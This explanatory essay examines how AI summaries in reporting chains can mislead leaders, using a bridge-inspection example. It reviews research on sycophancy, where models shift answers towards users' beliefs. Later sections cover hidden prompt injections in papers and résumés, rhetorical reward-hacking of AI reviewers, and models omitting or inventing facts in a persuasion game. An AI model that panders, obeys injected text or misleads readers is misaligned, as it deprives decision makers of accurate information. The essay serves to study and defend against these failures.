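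Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, including one in which a partner delegated work through four managers. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the score above the single agent's. It is unclear whether the extra layer of managers did harm. With Claude Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the layered team scored 0.95 points below a single agent on a seven-point scale, and the flat team, which lacked that layer, scored 0.81 below. When only scenarios with complete data were compared, the flat team scored lower than the layered one.

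All the agents were Claude models, and none of them was summarizing reports for a leader. But a reporting chain divides the work in a similar way. Each model is responsible for one document, and none is responsible for whether the last page matches the first notes. In the bridge example, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one agent that is responsible for the minister's page and can open the team's notes, the only document that includes the number of bearings the contractor tested.

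## Summaries that lean towards what the leader believes

The notes on the Mill Lane bridge lost facts on the way up no matter who would read the final page. An AI assistant may also drop different facts for different readers. Suppose one minister thinks bridge repairs can wait and another thinks they are urgent. If both ask the assistant for a briefing on the same inspection report, each may get a page that supports what they already thought.

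### Agreement in substance and in tone

Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral, MIT researchers whose project LaMontagne describes, distinguish two forms of this tendency, sycophancy. In numerical sycophancy, the model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. In verbal sycophancy, it flatters and reassures the user.

Suppose an inspection report supports a repair cost of $15 million, but the minister expects $10 million. An assistant that reports $12 million in neutral language does more harm than one that praises the minister's eye for waste but reports $15 million, because the flattery doesn't mislead anyone about the cost. A summary can also lean towards the minister's view without containing a wrong figure, if the assistant fills the page with findings that suit the minister and leaves out the others.

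The content of an AI's answer seems to matter more than its tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict. Fortune (2026) reports that Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said that changing the tone of the answers while keeping their content the same had made no difference. If the same is true at work, telling an assistant not to flatter anyone would leave most of the problem in place.

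### How training on approval produces it

Developers usually first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train it on examples of good answers to instructions. The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same question. A person, or a program that imitates people's choices, picks the better answer, and training makes answers like it more likely. If raters choose the answer that agrees with them slightly more often than they should, thousands of comparisons can teach the model to agree, even if nobody intends it.

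In an extreme case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it four days later. When one user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of the user for speaking out. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

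OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. Expert testers had said the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but the company released the update because users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had used users' approval both to help train the model and to decide whether it was ready.

The episode shows that approval ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but not that they are the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table averages the results across the models. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

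| What the model does | After text training | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

For opinions and advice, most of the increase in sycophancy came from the example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models gave up correct answers most often before they were given any example answers.

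These models were small and, unlike OpenAI's update, their preference training did not use a stream of ratings from live users, so the two findings are compatible. Human approval may also affect a model before preference training, because developers choose example answers they think are good. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers who want less sycophancy should look at all their training data, not only the raters' choices.

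### What reveals the leader's view

A model can lean towards a leader's belief only if something in its input, often the question, reveals that belief. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) describe two people who ask an assistant about the evidence on intermittent fasting. One hopes it works, the other suspects it is a fad, and the assistant tells each of them that they are right. It tells the first that fasting has benefits for weight and the second that ordinary dieting works just as well, and both statements could be true.

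A minister who asks "Why can the Mill Lane bridge wait until spring?" reveals as much as the people in that example did. Small changes in wording also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user asked a question instead of making an assertion.

Even a neutral question may produce a slanted summary if the assistant stores notes about its user. A note that the minister dislikes spending requests before an election could affect every later briefing. An assistant with access to the minister's inbox can also see what the minister has told colleagues. The analyst in Prendergast's model of yes-men had to guess the manager's opinion from a remark in a meeting, but the assistant may have the leader's opinion in writing.

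An assistant sometimes has good reason to change its answer after hearing from the leader. If the minister writes that the contractor has now tested the other four bearings, the assistant should change its summary. It is being sycophantic if it changes the summary because the minister sounded confident.

### When a company wants its model to look reliable

Cheng and Reshidi propose a cause of sycophancy that doesn't depend on anyone rewarding agreement. Their paper, dated December 1, 2026, presents a theoretical model and tests no actual assistants. In the model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, perhaps based on mathematics tests. A user asking about something else can't tell whether the AI is that reliable on her topic, so she judges it by its answers. The company wants her to believe the AI is as reliable as advertised, and decides in advance, through training, how it will turn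 its findings into answers.

In the model, an AI's reliability is a number between 0 and 1, called precision. It is the weight the AI should give to its own evidence, with the rest going to what the user already believes. Suppose a minister reasonably expects a repair to cost $10 million and the AI's evidence points to $20 million. The AI's best estimate is $15 million with a precision of 0.5, and $18 million with a precision of 0.8. A more reliable AI therefore tends to give answers farther from what the user expected.

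An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's belief than the AI's own best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. If the AI's precision is 0.5 but the company advertises it as 0.8, $13 million would be a sycophantic answer and $17 million an exaggerated one.

Let T be the distance from the user's belief to the AI's best estimate, and Y the distance to the answer it gives. The user checks an answer at distance d with probability c(d), and a check reveals the truth. The company's best policy is the one that minimizes this loss:

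loss = KL(Q, P) + D₀ × E[c(|Y|)] + (1 / 2v) × E[c(|Y|) × (Y − T)²]

Each of the three parts is a way for the AI to give itself away:

- KL(Q, P) is the loss from the answers alone. It measures how much the spread of the AI's answers, Q, differs from the spread P that an AI as good as advertised would produce. It is zero if they are the same.
- D₀ × E[c(|Y|)] is the loss from being checked at all. D₀ is the average cost of one check to an AI that answers honestly, and E means the average over all answers.
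- The last part is the extra loss when the AI has moved its answer away from its best estimate. It grows with the square of the move. The number v is the uncertainty that would remain for an AI as good as advertised.

A check hurts even an honest AI, because a less reliable AI's answers tend to be farther from the truth. If a is its actual precision and b the advertised one, the cost of one check is

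D₀ = ½ × [ (1 − a)/(1 − b) − 1 − ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ]

With a at 0.5 and b at 0.8, the ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Its natural logarithm is about 0.92, so D₀ is half of 2.5 − 1 − 0.92, or about 0.29. The log odds that the AI is as good as advertised fall by this amount, which multiplies the odds by about 0.75. A user who thought the chance was 50 percent would now put it at about 43 percent.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company can ignore the middle part of the loss, because the AI's answers don't affect it. The best policy is then to always exaggerate, since bold answers make the AI look more reliable. In the repair example, the AI's answer would be $16.3 million if the minister never checked and about $15.5 million if the minister checked every answer. Checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because a slight exaggeration adds very little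 to the loss.

If the user checks surprising answers more often, an answer close to her belief is safer. When the difference is large enough, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. Suppose the user is a minister who checks almost every answer that is even slightly surprising. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, a condition in the paper guarantees some sycophancy if she checks fewer than about 19 percent of the answers that match her expectations.

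Cheng and Reshidi calculate another example, in which the AI's actual precision is 0.3 and its advertised precision is 0.97. The user never checks an answer that is exactly what she expected, and the chance of a check rises towards 25 percent as answers become more surprising. The AI then shifts its answer towards her belief in about 85 percent of cases. It exaggerates in the rest, where its findings are already so surprising that a more extreme answer hardly raises the chance of a check.

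A leader may have good reason to check this way. If a minister gets blamed for a mistake only after departing from existing policy, it makes sense to check the answers that call for a change. But a user who only wants an accurate figure has less reason to check surprising answers, because in this model they are more likely to come from a reliable AI.

The theory also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It fades when the AI is nearly as good as advertised, because there is little to hide. It also fades when the AI knows almost nothing about a topic, because its honest answers would then hardly differ from the user's belief, so it has to exaggerate to look informed. Cheng and Reshidi cite research by Çelebi and colleagues in which models accepted a supposed expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This result fits the theory but doesn't test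 it, because other explanations would also fit.

The paper gives no evidence that AI companies follow such a policy. It also assumes that the company knows how reliable its AI is on each topic and that the user knows how the company trained it to answer, which few ministers would know. But a leader who questions only unwelcome reports could have a similar effect on human staff, who would learn that reports close to the leader's view don't get questioned.

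### How far current models lean

The project by Raux and colleagues includes a 2026 benchmark of numerical and verbal sycophancy in leading models. LaMontagne's article describes the benchmark's design but gives no scores. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) does report scores for sycophancy in substance.

They chose 349 claims about the world, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. For each claim, AI models wrote 32 messages from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view. The messages were supposed to contain no new evidence, and two AI judges screened out any that did. The judges also estimated how strongly each message and each answer supported the claim, based on what its writer would consider a fair price for a bet that the claim was true.

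The score comes from a line fitted to the results for each claim:

log odds of the answer = constant + slope × log odds of the message

The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's apparent belief makes no difference to the answer. If the user's apparent belief rises from 50 to 90 percent, the belief expressed in an answer that started at 50 percent rises to about 61 percent with a score of 20, and to 82 percent with a score of 70.

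Botas and colleagues tested 18 models with conversational messages, in which the user wanted an answer to a question, and with instructions, in which the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted or cast doubt on it. The table shows six of the leading models as of August 2026, though some of their developers have since released newer ones.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score with instructions |
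|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models leaned more towards what the user believed when they had a task to do. This matters for briefings because asking for one gives the model a task. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report that supports sending the patient home. A model that writes the report without comment may have accepted a claim it would have questioned in conversation.

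Following a user's assumption is sometimes fine, since someone preparing for a debate may want arguments for only one side. The instruction score therefore counts only messages where two other AI judges were confident that the truth mattered to the user or that the stakes were high. A model can also do the task and be honest. When one user asked for a health sign with an exaggerated figure, Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

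The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. Switching between the two AI judges changed every model's instruction score by 6 to 34 points. The test also covers only single messages in English. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Jain and colleagues that Botas and colleagues cite, suggests that assistants that remember earlier conversations may lean more than these scores indicate.

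*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) used situations closer to a leader's work. The researchers wrote 30 business scenarios, from product launches to daily schedules, and added three kinds of flaw to the managers' instructions. Some instructions made no sense, such as defining broad adoption of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Some were impossible, such as moving half of the customers who bought bottles to a new format without selling fewer bottles. Others were unethical, such as inventing the cause of a fault to meet a client's deadline.

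The researchers recorded whether a model accepted the flaw, mentioned it but still tried to comply, or refused to continue without clarification. Some of the four models challenged flawed assumptions, and others tended to go along with them. A model that accepts an impossible target may not have noticed the problem, so the test doesn't measure only the tendency to agree. Mentioning the flaw but still complying is also risky in a reporting chain, because the next summary may keep the plan and drop a warning added at the end.

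### Advice that brought opposing choices closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people became less extreme after consulting AI assistants, although one would expect the opposite if assistants lean towards their users' beliefs. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each made 10 decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest money, what tax someone owed, or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the AI had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

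The table shows the average gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings. The gap is measured in standard deviations, which here show how much choices varied among people who didn't talk to an AI.

| Condition | Share of the AI's points that favored the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary AI | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic AI | 77% | 1.00 |

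The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic, but talking to it reduced the gap by about a fifth. When decisions had a correct answer, people also made them more accurately after talking to it. With the more sycophantic AI, the gap was about the same as with no AI. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82.3 percent expected a sycophantic AI to widen the gap.

One explanation is that users learned from the 38 percent of points that went against them, and allowed for the AI's bias. Suppose an assistant normally makes 62 supporting points out of 100 when the evidence is evenly balanced. A user who is used to this can treat 62 as neutral and 50 as a sign that the evidence is against them. The correction fails if the assistant is more biased than the user expects, as the more sycophantic AI may have been. People who rarely used AI also moved less towards the other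 group, perhaps because they didn't know how much to discount what it told them, though this evidence is only correlational.

The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them made more supporting than opposing points overall, but the share of supporting points had not grown since 2024. Participants rated the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful than the ordinary one, so user demand may not push companies to make models more agreeable, at least for decisions like these. Cheng and Reshidi report that users did prefer and trust the sycophantic models in the experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues.

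Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which an assistant shows users a biased selection of the evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper's finding that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms a guess. But that finding comes from one classic psychological task, and the experiment with 30 decisions is much broader. On current evidence, an ordinary assistant is more likely to moderate a person's first leaning than to strengthen it.

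This is a serious objection to the idea that AI briefings trap leaders in their own beliefs. It may not apply to every briefing, because the participants had read a full description of each decision before they talked to the AI. The AI could mention points they had missed, but it couldn't hide the facts of the decision. A minister who reads only a summary doesn't have that protection. The minister may get the right impression on average by allowing for an assistant's usual optimism, but can't work out from this that a contractor left four bearings untested.

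The study's comparison group also had no advice, whereas a leader usually has staff. The participants had formed their leanings only moments earlier, while a minister may have defended a policy in public for years. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identities. These are reasons to test leaders separately, but they don't show that leaders would do worse.

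Almost all of this evidence is about advice and answers, not summaries. None of these experiments had a model summarize the same long report several times, changed only what the reader seemed to believe, and compared the decisions that the summaries led to. Lee and colleagues' test of decision flips could be adapted for this by telling the summarizing model that the reader expects a company's shares to rise or fall. So far, the closest evidence is the higher scores that Botas and colleagues found for instructions, but those came from claims about the world, not from documents a model had to condense.

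### Compared with a human yes-man

A human yes-man expects to gain something. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business describes work by the game theorist Robert Axelrod that distinguishes people who praise a leader to stay in favor from those who first weigh the costs and benefits. Both respond to what the leader can do for them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts this deliberate behavior with AI sycophancy, which results from a system's design, training data and objectives.

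An assistant has no career to protect, so some remedies that work on people won't work on it. A leader who promises never to punish bad news may get franker reports from a deputy, but the assistant has no fear of punishment for the promise to remove. It learned to agree in training that ended before the leader first used it, partly because strangers approved of agreeable answers. Even a leader who has rewarded frankness for a whole career may therefore get agreeable summaries.

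An AI assistant can also agree with thousands of people in separate conversations, while a yes-man on the staff has only a few superiors to please, and colleagues who hear him tell two superiors different things may stop trusting him. If every level of an organization uses an assistant, each summary may lean towards what the person who asked for it believes.

The effect on the final report depends on whether those people share a belief. Suppose an inspection supports a cost of $15 million, and everyone above the inspector expects $10 million. If each of four summaries moves the figure a tenth of the way towards what its reader expects, the minister sees about $13.3 million. If the district manager expects $20 million instead, the first summary raises the figure to $15.5 million, and the next three lower it to about $14 million. Differences of opinion inside an organization offset some of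 the bias. They are least likely to help where everyone knows what the leader thinks and phrases their requests to match.

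## Reports written to influence the AI that reads them

A contractor who wants the Mill Lane bridge to stay open can't change what the minister asks an AI assistant, but may have written the report that the assistant summarizes. If the contractor knows that a model will read the report first, they can write it to influence the summary. Staff, suppliers and lobbyists can do the same.

A manipulated input is material that someone has written or altered to make an AI summarize it in their favor. Not all writing for an AI counts as manipulation. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that improve the work or make it easier to assess from changes that only shift the verdict while the evidence stays the same. Adding test results for the four untested bearings would improve the contractor's report, while calling the two existing tests "a targeted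 inspection program" would add no evidence.

Most of the research concerns peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal decides whether to accept it. Some reviewers now have an AI read the paper, and authors know this. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI helped write at least 15.8 percent of the reviews for one leading machine learning conference in 2024. A committee then relies on those reviews, much as a minister relies on a deputy's summary.

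### Clear writing for the summarizer

In the Comms With AI interview *Writing internal comms for AI*, Luke Sinclair and Gemma Saint, who advise companies on communicating with staff, recommend writing policy pages "for the summariser first." They worry mainly about outdated pages, because organizations keep several versions of a policy and an AI assistant may confidently repeat an old one. The interview cites a Fresh survey of 1,000 professionals in the United Kingdom and the United States, in which 88 percent used AI to summarize workplace communications and 95 percent trusted the summaries to catch the key points.

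A bridge team that follows this advice might put the weight limit in the same sentence as its conclusion, so that a model is less likely to keep one without the other. The minister then gets a more accurate summary that includes the team's main point, and anyone who opens the report can see exactly how the team wrote it. However, this puts colleagues who write less well at a disadvantage. If another team mentions an equally serious crack deep in a rambling memo, the minister may hear only about the first bridge.

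### Emphasis and repetition

The contractor could also open with the two successful tests, repeat in every section that the bridge is safe until spring, and mention the untested bearings once, in an appendix. Every sentence would be true, but the minister would probably read in the summary that the bridge is safe. Someone who read the whole report could find the mention of the untested bearings, but wouldn't necessarily think the contractor had done anything wrong.

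Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewrote entire scientific papers without changing the evidence, using an AI reviewer's comments to guide each revision. Across three reviewer models, the rewriting succeeded 75.1 percent of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. In a second experiment, rewriting raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

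*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) follows one paper through this process. The paper proposed a way to measure quality, and the AI reviewer criticized it for testing the method on only two datasets. The rewritten version described the same two datasets as complementary. The AI reviewer then softened its criticism and listed the complementary datasets as a strength. Of its six original criticisms, three disappeared and three became milder, although the problems all remained.

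These results may overstate what an ordinary rewrite achieves. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that most such studies look for revisions that raise scores. This paper kept every rewritten version, including those that scored lower than the original. A contractor who rewrites a report once, without testing it on a model, might gain nothing.

AI reviewers also seem to miss important changes. In another study that Wang and colleagues review, researchers made 391 edits that broke the link between a paper's claims and its evidence, and 540 edits that left the science intact. The AI reviewers' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of edit. Human reviewers also respond to style, and the study tested scoring rather than summarizing. But if an AI reacts to wording and overlooks missing evidence, a writer can easily mislead it without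 lying.

### Many documents with one message

Repetition can also be spread across many documents. Suppose a ministry asks the public about a weight limit and receives 200 submissions, 120 of them against it. A haulage lobby then uses AI to write 300 objections, each in a different style and under a different name. An assistant that counts submissions will report that 84 percent are opposed, when only 60 percent of the genuine ones are.

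The minister sees an accurate count, but the submissions are misleading and make the lobby appear to have wide support. Someone who read all 500 might notice that they repeat the same few arguments, but the ministry uses an assistant because nobody has time to read them. Checking a handful wouldn't reveal the repetition, because each one looks like an ordinary letter.

Aghaebe and colleagues observed that many summarizing systems favor common views, so the extra letters could also push a rare but serious objection out of the summary. Organized letter-writing is much older than AI, which mainly makes campaigns cheaper and the letters less alike. Any estimate of how far such a campaign would change a current model's summary is an inference from how these systems work, not a measured result.

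### Hidden instructions

The most covert method is to hide instructions to the AI from a document's human readers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had done this in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers. Ten contained only an instruction to give a positive review, three contained only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three had detailed instructions on what the AI should praise and which minor faults it could mention.

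An author who succeeds in influencing the AI gets a favorable review regardless of the paper's quality. The person who asked for the review sees normal, well-organized praise and wouldn't find the cause by reading the paper on screen.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defense because a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, and these instructions all helped the author. Lin also notes that the rules were inconsistent. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46 percent banned AI in peer review, 32 percent allowed limited use and 22 percent gave no guidance.

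The 18 papers are a minimum, because authors could hide instructions in the version they send to a conference and remove them before posting the paper publicly. People have also used hidden text outside science. In March 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information, and job applicants soon hid instructions in résumés.

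It is less clear how often such instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one from a real preprint. The model ignored the request to leave out the paper's faults, and its review was positive with or without the hidden text. Lin's own test found no effect when the user asked for critical comments. But Lin also cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

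Lin also gives a success rate of 98.6 percent, but that figure seems to describe something narrower. Wang and colleagues report the same figure for harmless markers that conference organizers can hide in papers to make AI-written reviews include a telltale citation. Making a model add a citation is easier than making it change its verdict. The organizers of one 2026 conference used markers, followed by manual checks, to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to.

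Hidden text is riskier for the writer than slanted emphasis, because the intent is hard to deny once someone finds the text. A contractor who mentioned the untested bearings in an appendix can always say that was a layout choice.

### How well current models resist

Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The table gives results for several versions of Anthropic's Claude. They come from VentureBeat and The Decoder, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draw on Anthropic's documents and on tests by the security firm Gray Swan.

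| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
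| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | 129 web browsing scenarios | | 0% |

The settings differ too much to compare most rows. But the results for Opus 4.6 show that a model can be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another, and those for Opus 4.5 show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 10 attempts 38 percent of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 99 percent of the time. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that some attacks keep failing however often someone repeats them.

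Opus 5 came out in July 2026, about five months after Opus 4.6, so resistance has improved quickly, though not with every release. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, although safeguards in its products closed the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls that model the company's most robust to date on an external test of indirect injection.

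Resistance also depends on how a document reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the weakness concerns text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5. A minister does this when copying a supplier's report into a chat window. The weakness may arise because pasted text is part of the user's own message, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish from the user's request.

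According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks that a user typed into the chat rarely worked against GPT-5.6, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An assistant that prepares briefings from an inbox is exposed to the second kind, because it reads mostly outside content.

An organization that merges thousands of routine reports may well choose a cheap model, so it also matters how well cheap models ignore hidden commands. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the company's low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved at this.

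These tests count how often a model follows an outsider's instructions. A model could pass all of them and still repeat the contractor's emphasis, because a slanted report contains no instructions for the model to reject. Wang and colleagues make the same point about software that scans papers for hidden text. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Slanted writing is even harder to define as an attack than prompt injection is.

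### When the reader can check only some claims

A ministry's assistant may be able to look up a supplier's test certificates but not the supplier's promise of good service. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied this mixture with a game called MixTalk. One AI, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It writes a message that may omit or misstate any of them. Another AI, the receiver, can check half of the facts in principle, but has a budget of at most eight checks. It then estimates all the facts. Their payoffs are

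receiver: −error − λ × cost of checks  
sender: value of the receiver's estimates − γ × cost of claims

λ and γ set how much the costs matter. The sender does best if the receiver overestimates some facts and gets others right, and it pays a penalty if a check exposes a lie. The rules exclude hidden instructions, so the sender has to persuade by what it claims and leaves out.

Five models played each other in both roles. The table shows their average results with 24 facts. The receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus a penalty for the checks it made.

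| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse." This is true of the first four models, but GPT-4.1 mini did worst in both roles. The table also suggests that the weaker receivers were not especially gullible, since all five models were about equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they paid for checks.

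In a further test, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote to GPT-5 mini under different rules, and how it misled GPT-5 mini depended on what GPT-5 mini could check. When Grok faced no penalty for its claims and GPT-5 mini could check nothing, a setup known as "cheap talk", Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When GPT-5 mini automatically learned the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing and left out unfavorable facts instead. GPT-5 mini was most accurate under this rule and least accurate when it could check nothing.

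The Chinese propaganda department behaved similarly when it withheld complaints instead of falsifying them. A ministry that verifies every figure in suppliers' reports can therefore expect fewer false figures and more omissions. Omissions may also increase with length. Grok left out 8 percent of the facts, weighted by importance, when there were 12 and 50 percent when there were 24, although it also saved money by making fewer claims.

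Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok, acting as the receiver, statistics on how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim. This cut its checking costs by up to 18.7 percent without making its judgments worse.

### AI advisers with different interests

The sender in MixTalk had a reason to lie and often did. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when AI models were put in a position like that of the district manager who wants a larger repair grant. Each model was given the true value of a number and the rule for its own payoff, which was highest if the receiver chose a somewhat larger number. The model could then send the receiver one cheap-talk message.

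In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the manager can credibly report only a range. The models instead gave the exact figure plus the extra amount they were assigned to seek. If a district needs $6 million and its adviser wants $600,000 extra, the typical message would be $6.6 million.

The table applies the results to grants of up to $15 million. A message carries 100 percent of the information if it reveals the need completely and 0 percent if it reveals nothing.

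| Extra the adviser wants | Most messages that can be credible | Information passed on in theory | Information the models passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| $600,000 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| $1.2 million | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| $1.8 million | 2 | 18% | 82% |

These averages cover seven models and leave out an eighth because it often failed to follow the required format. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

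Such messages are informative but not true. The receiver in the benchmark was a statistical procedure that had learned what each message meant from many examples, so it could subtract the extra amount. A minister who reads a single report from a supplier's AI, without knowing what the supplier told the AI to aim for, would grant $600,000 too much.

The result is also weak evidence of honesty, because vagueness didn't benefit the adviser with this receiver. An adviser that wants $600,000 extra and reveals the need completely gets a grant $600,000 below what it wants. If it reports only the four ranges, the grant typically misses what it wants by about $1.8 million. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the newer reasoning models often worked out the correct ones, so they were able to be strategically vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results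 don't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits them.

### People have always written for their reader

A skeptic could reply that none of this is new. Lobbyists have long put their main message in the first line because busy officials skim. The analyst in Prendergast's model studied the manager's opinions before writing, and Soviet directors knew which figure earned a bonus. On this view, a careful reader should allow for a supplier who writes for an AI model in the same way as before.

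The objection is right about motives, but a model differs from a deputy in two ways. First, a supplier can practice on the model. A supplier with access to the same model can have it grade a hundred drafts of the same report in an evening, which no deputy would do. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback of this kind made hidden instructions more effective, sometimes against models the attacker hadn't practiced on.

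A trick that works on one copy of a model may also work on the others. Suppose 40 regional offices each assess a supplier's report, and a slanted passage has a 20 percent chance of misleading any one of them. If a deputy at each office judges the report independently, the passage will mislead about 8 of them, and the other 32 may object. If all the offices use one model that reacts the same way every time, the passage will mislead all 40 or none. A supplier who has practiced on the model can make misleading all 40 much more likely.

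In practice, copies of a model vary more than this, because offices give their assistants different instructions and the same model can give different answers to the same text. Wang and colleagues report that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, but also that some AI reviewers resist attacks that fool others. So a trick is likely to work on more copies of a model than deputies, but not on every copy.

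Uniformity can also help with defense. A company that finds a weakness can correct it in every copy of the model at once, much faster than it could retrain 40 deputies. But an update can introduce a new weakness in every office just as quickly, as Opus 5.5 did with pasted text.

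## Checks on the summary and routes around it

AI can also help a leader bypass the people and programs that shortened a report. If the minister's assistant can open the team's notes on the Mill Lane bridge, the minister can ask it how many bearings the contractor tested and learn within seconds that it was two out of six. Without the assistant, the minister would have to ask the division, which would ask the department, which would ask the team.

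A route like this is a bypass channel, meaning that it brings a leader information without passing through the levels in between. Leaders had such channels long before AI. Mao, for example, asked his guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. But these channels carried little information, because somebody had to travel to collect it or take the time to read it. In Pan and Chen's study, provincial officials could have read most of the withheld complaints online but apparently didn't make the effort, whereas a language model could sort all of them in an afternoon.

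Mark Zuckerberg's agent at Meta is an attempt at such a channel. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agent draws on project indexes, chat logs and work files, and contacts colleagues or their agents directly. No figures on its accuracy appear to be public.

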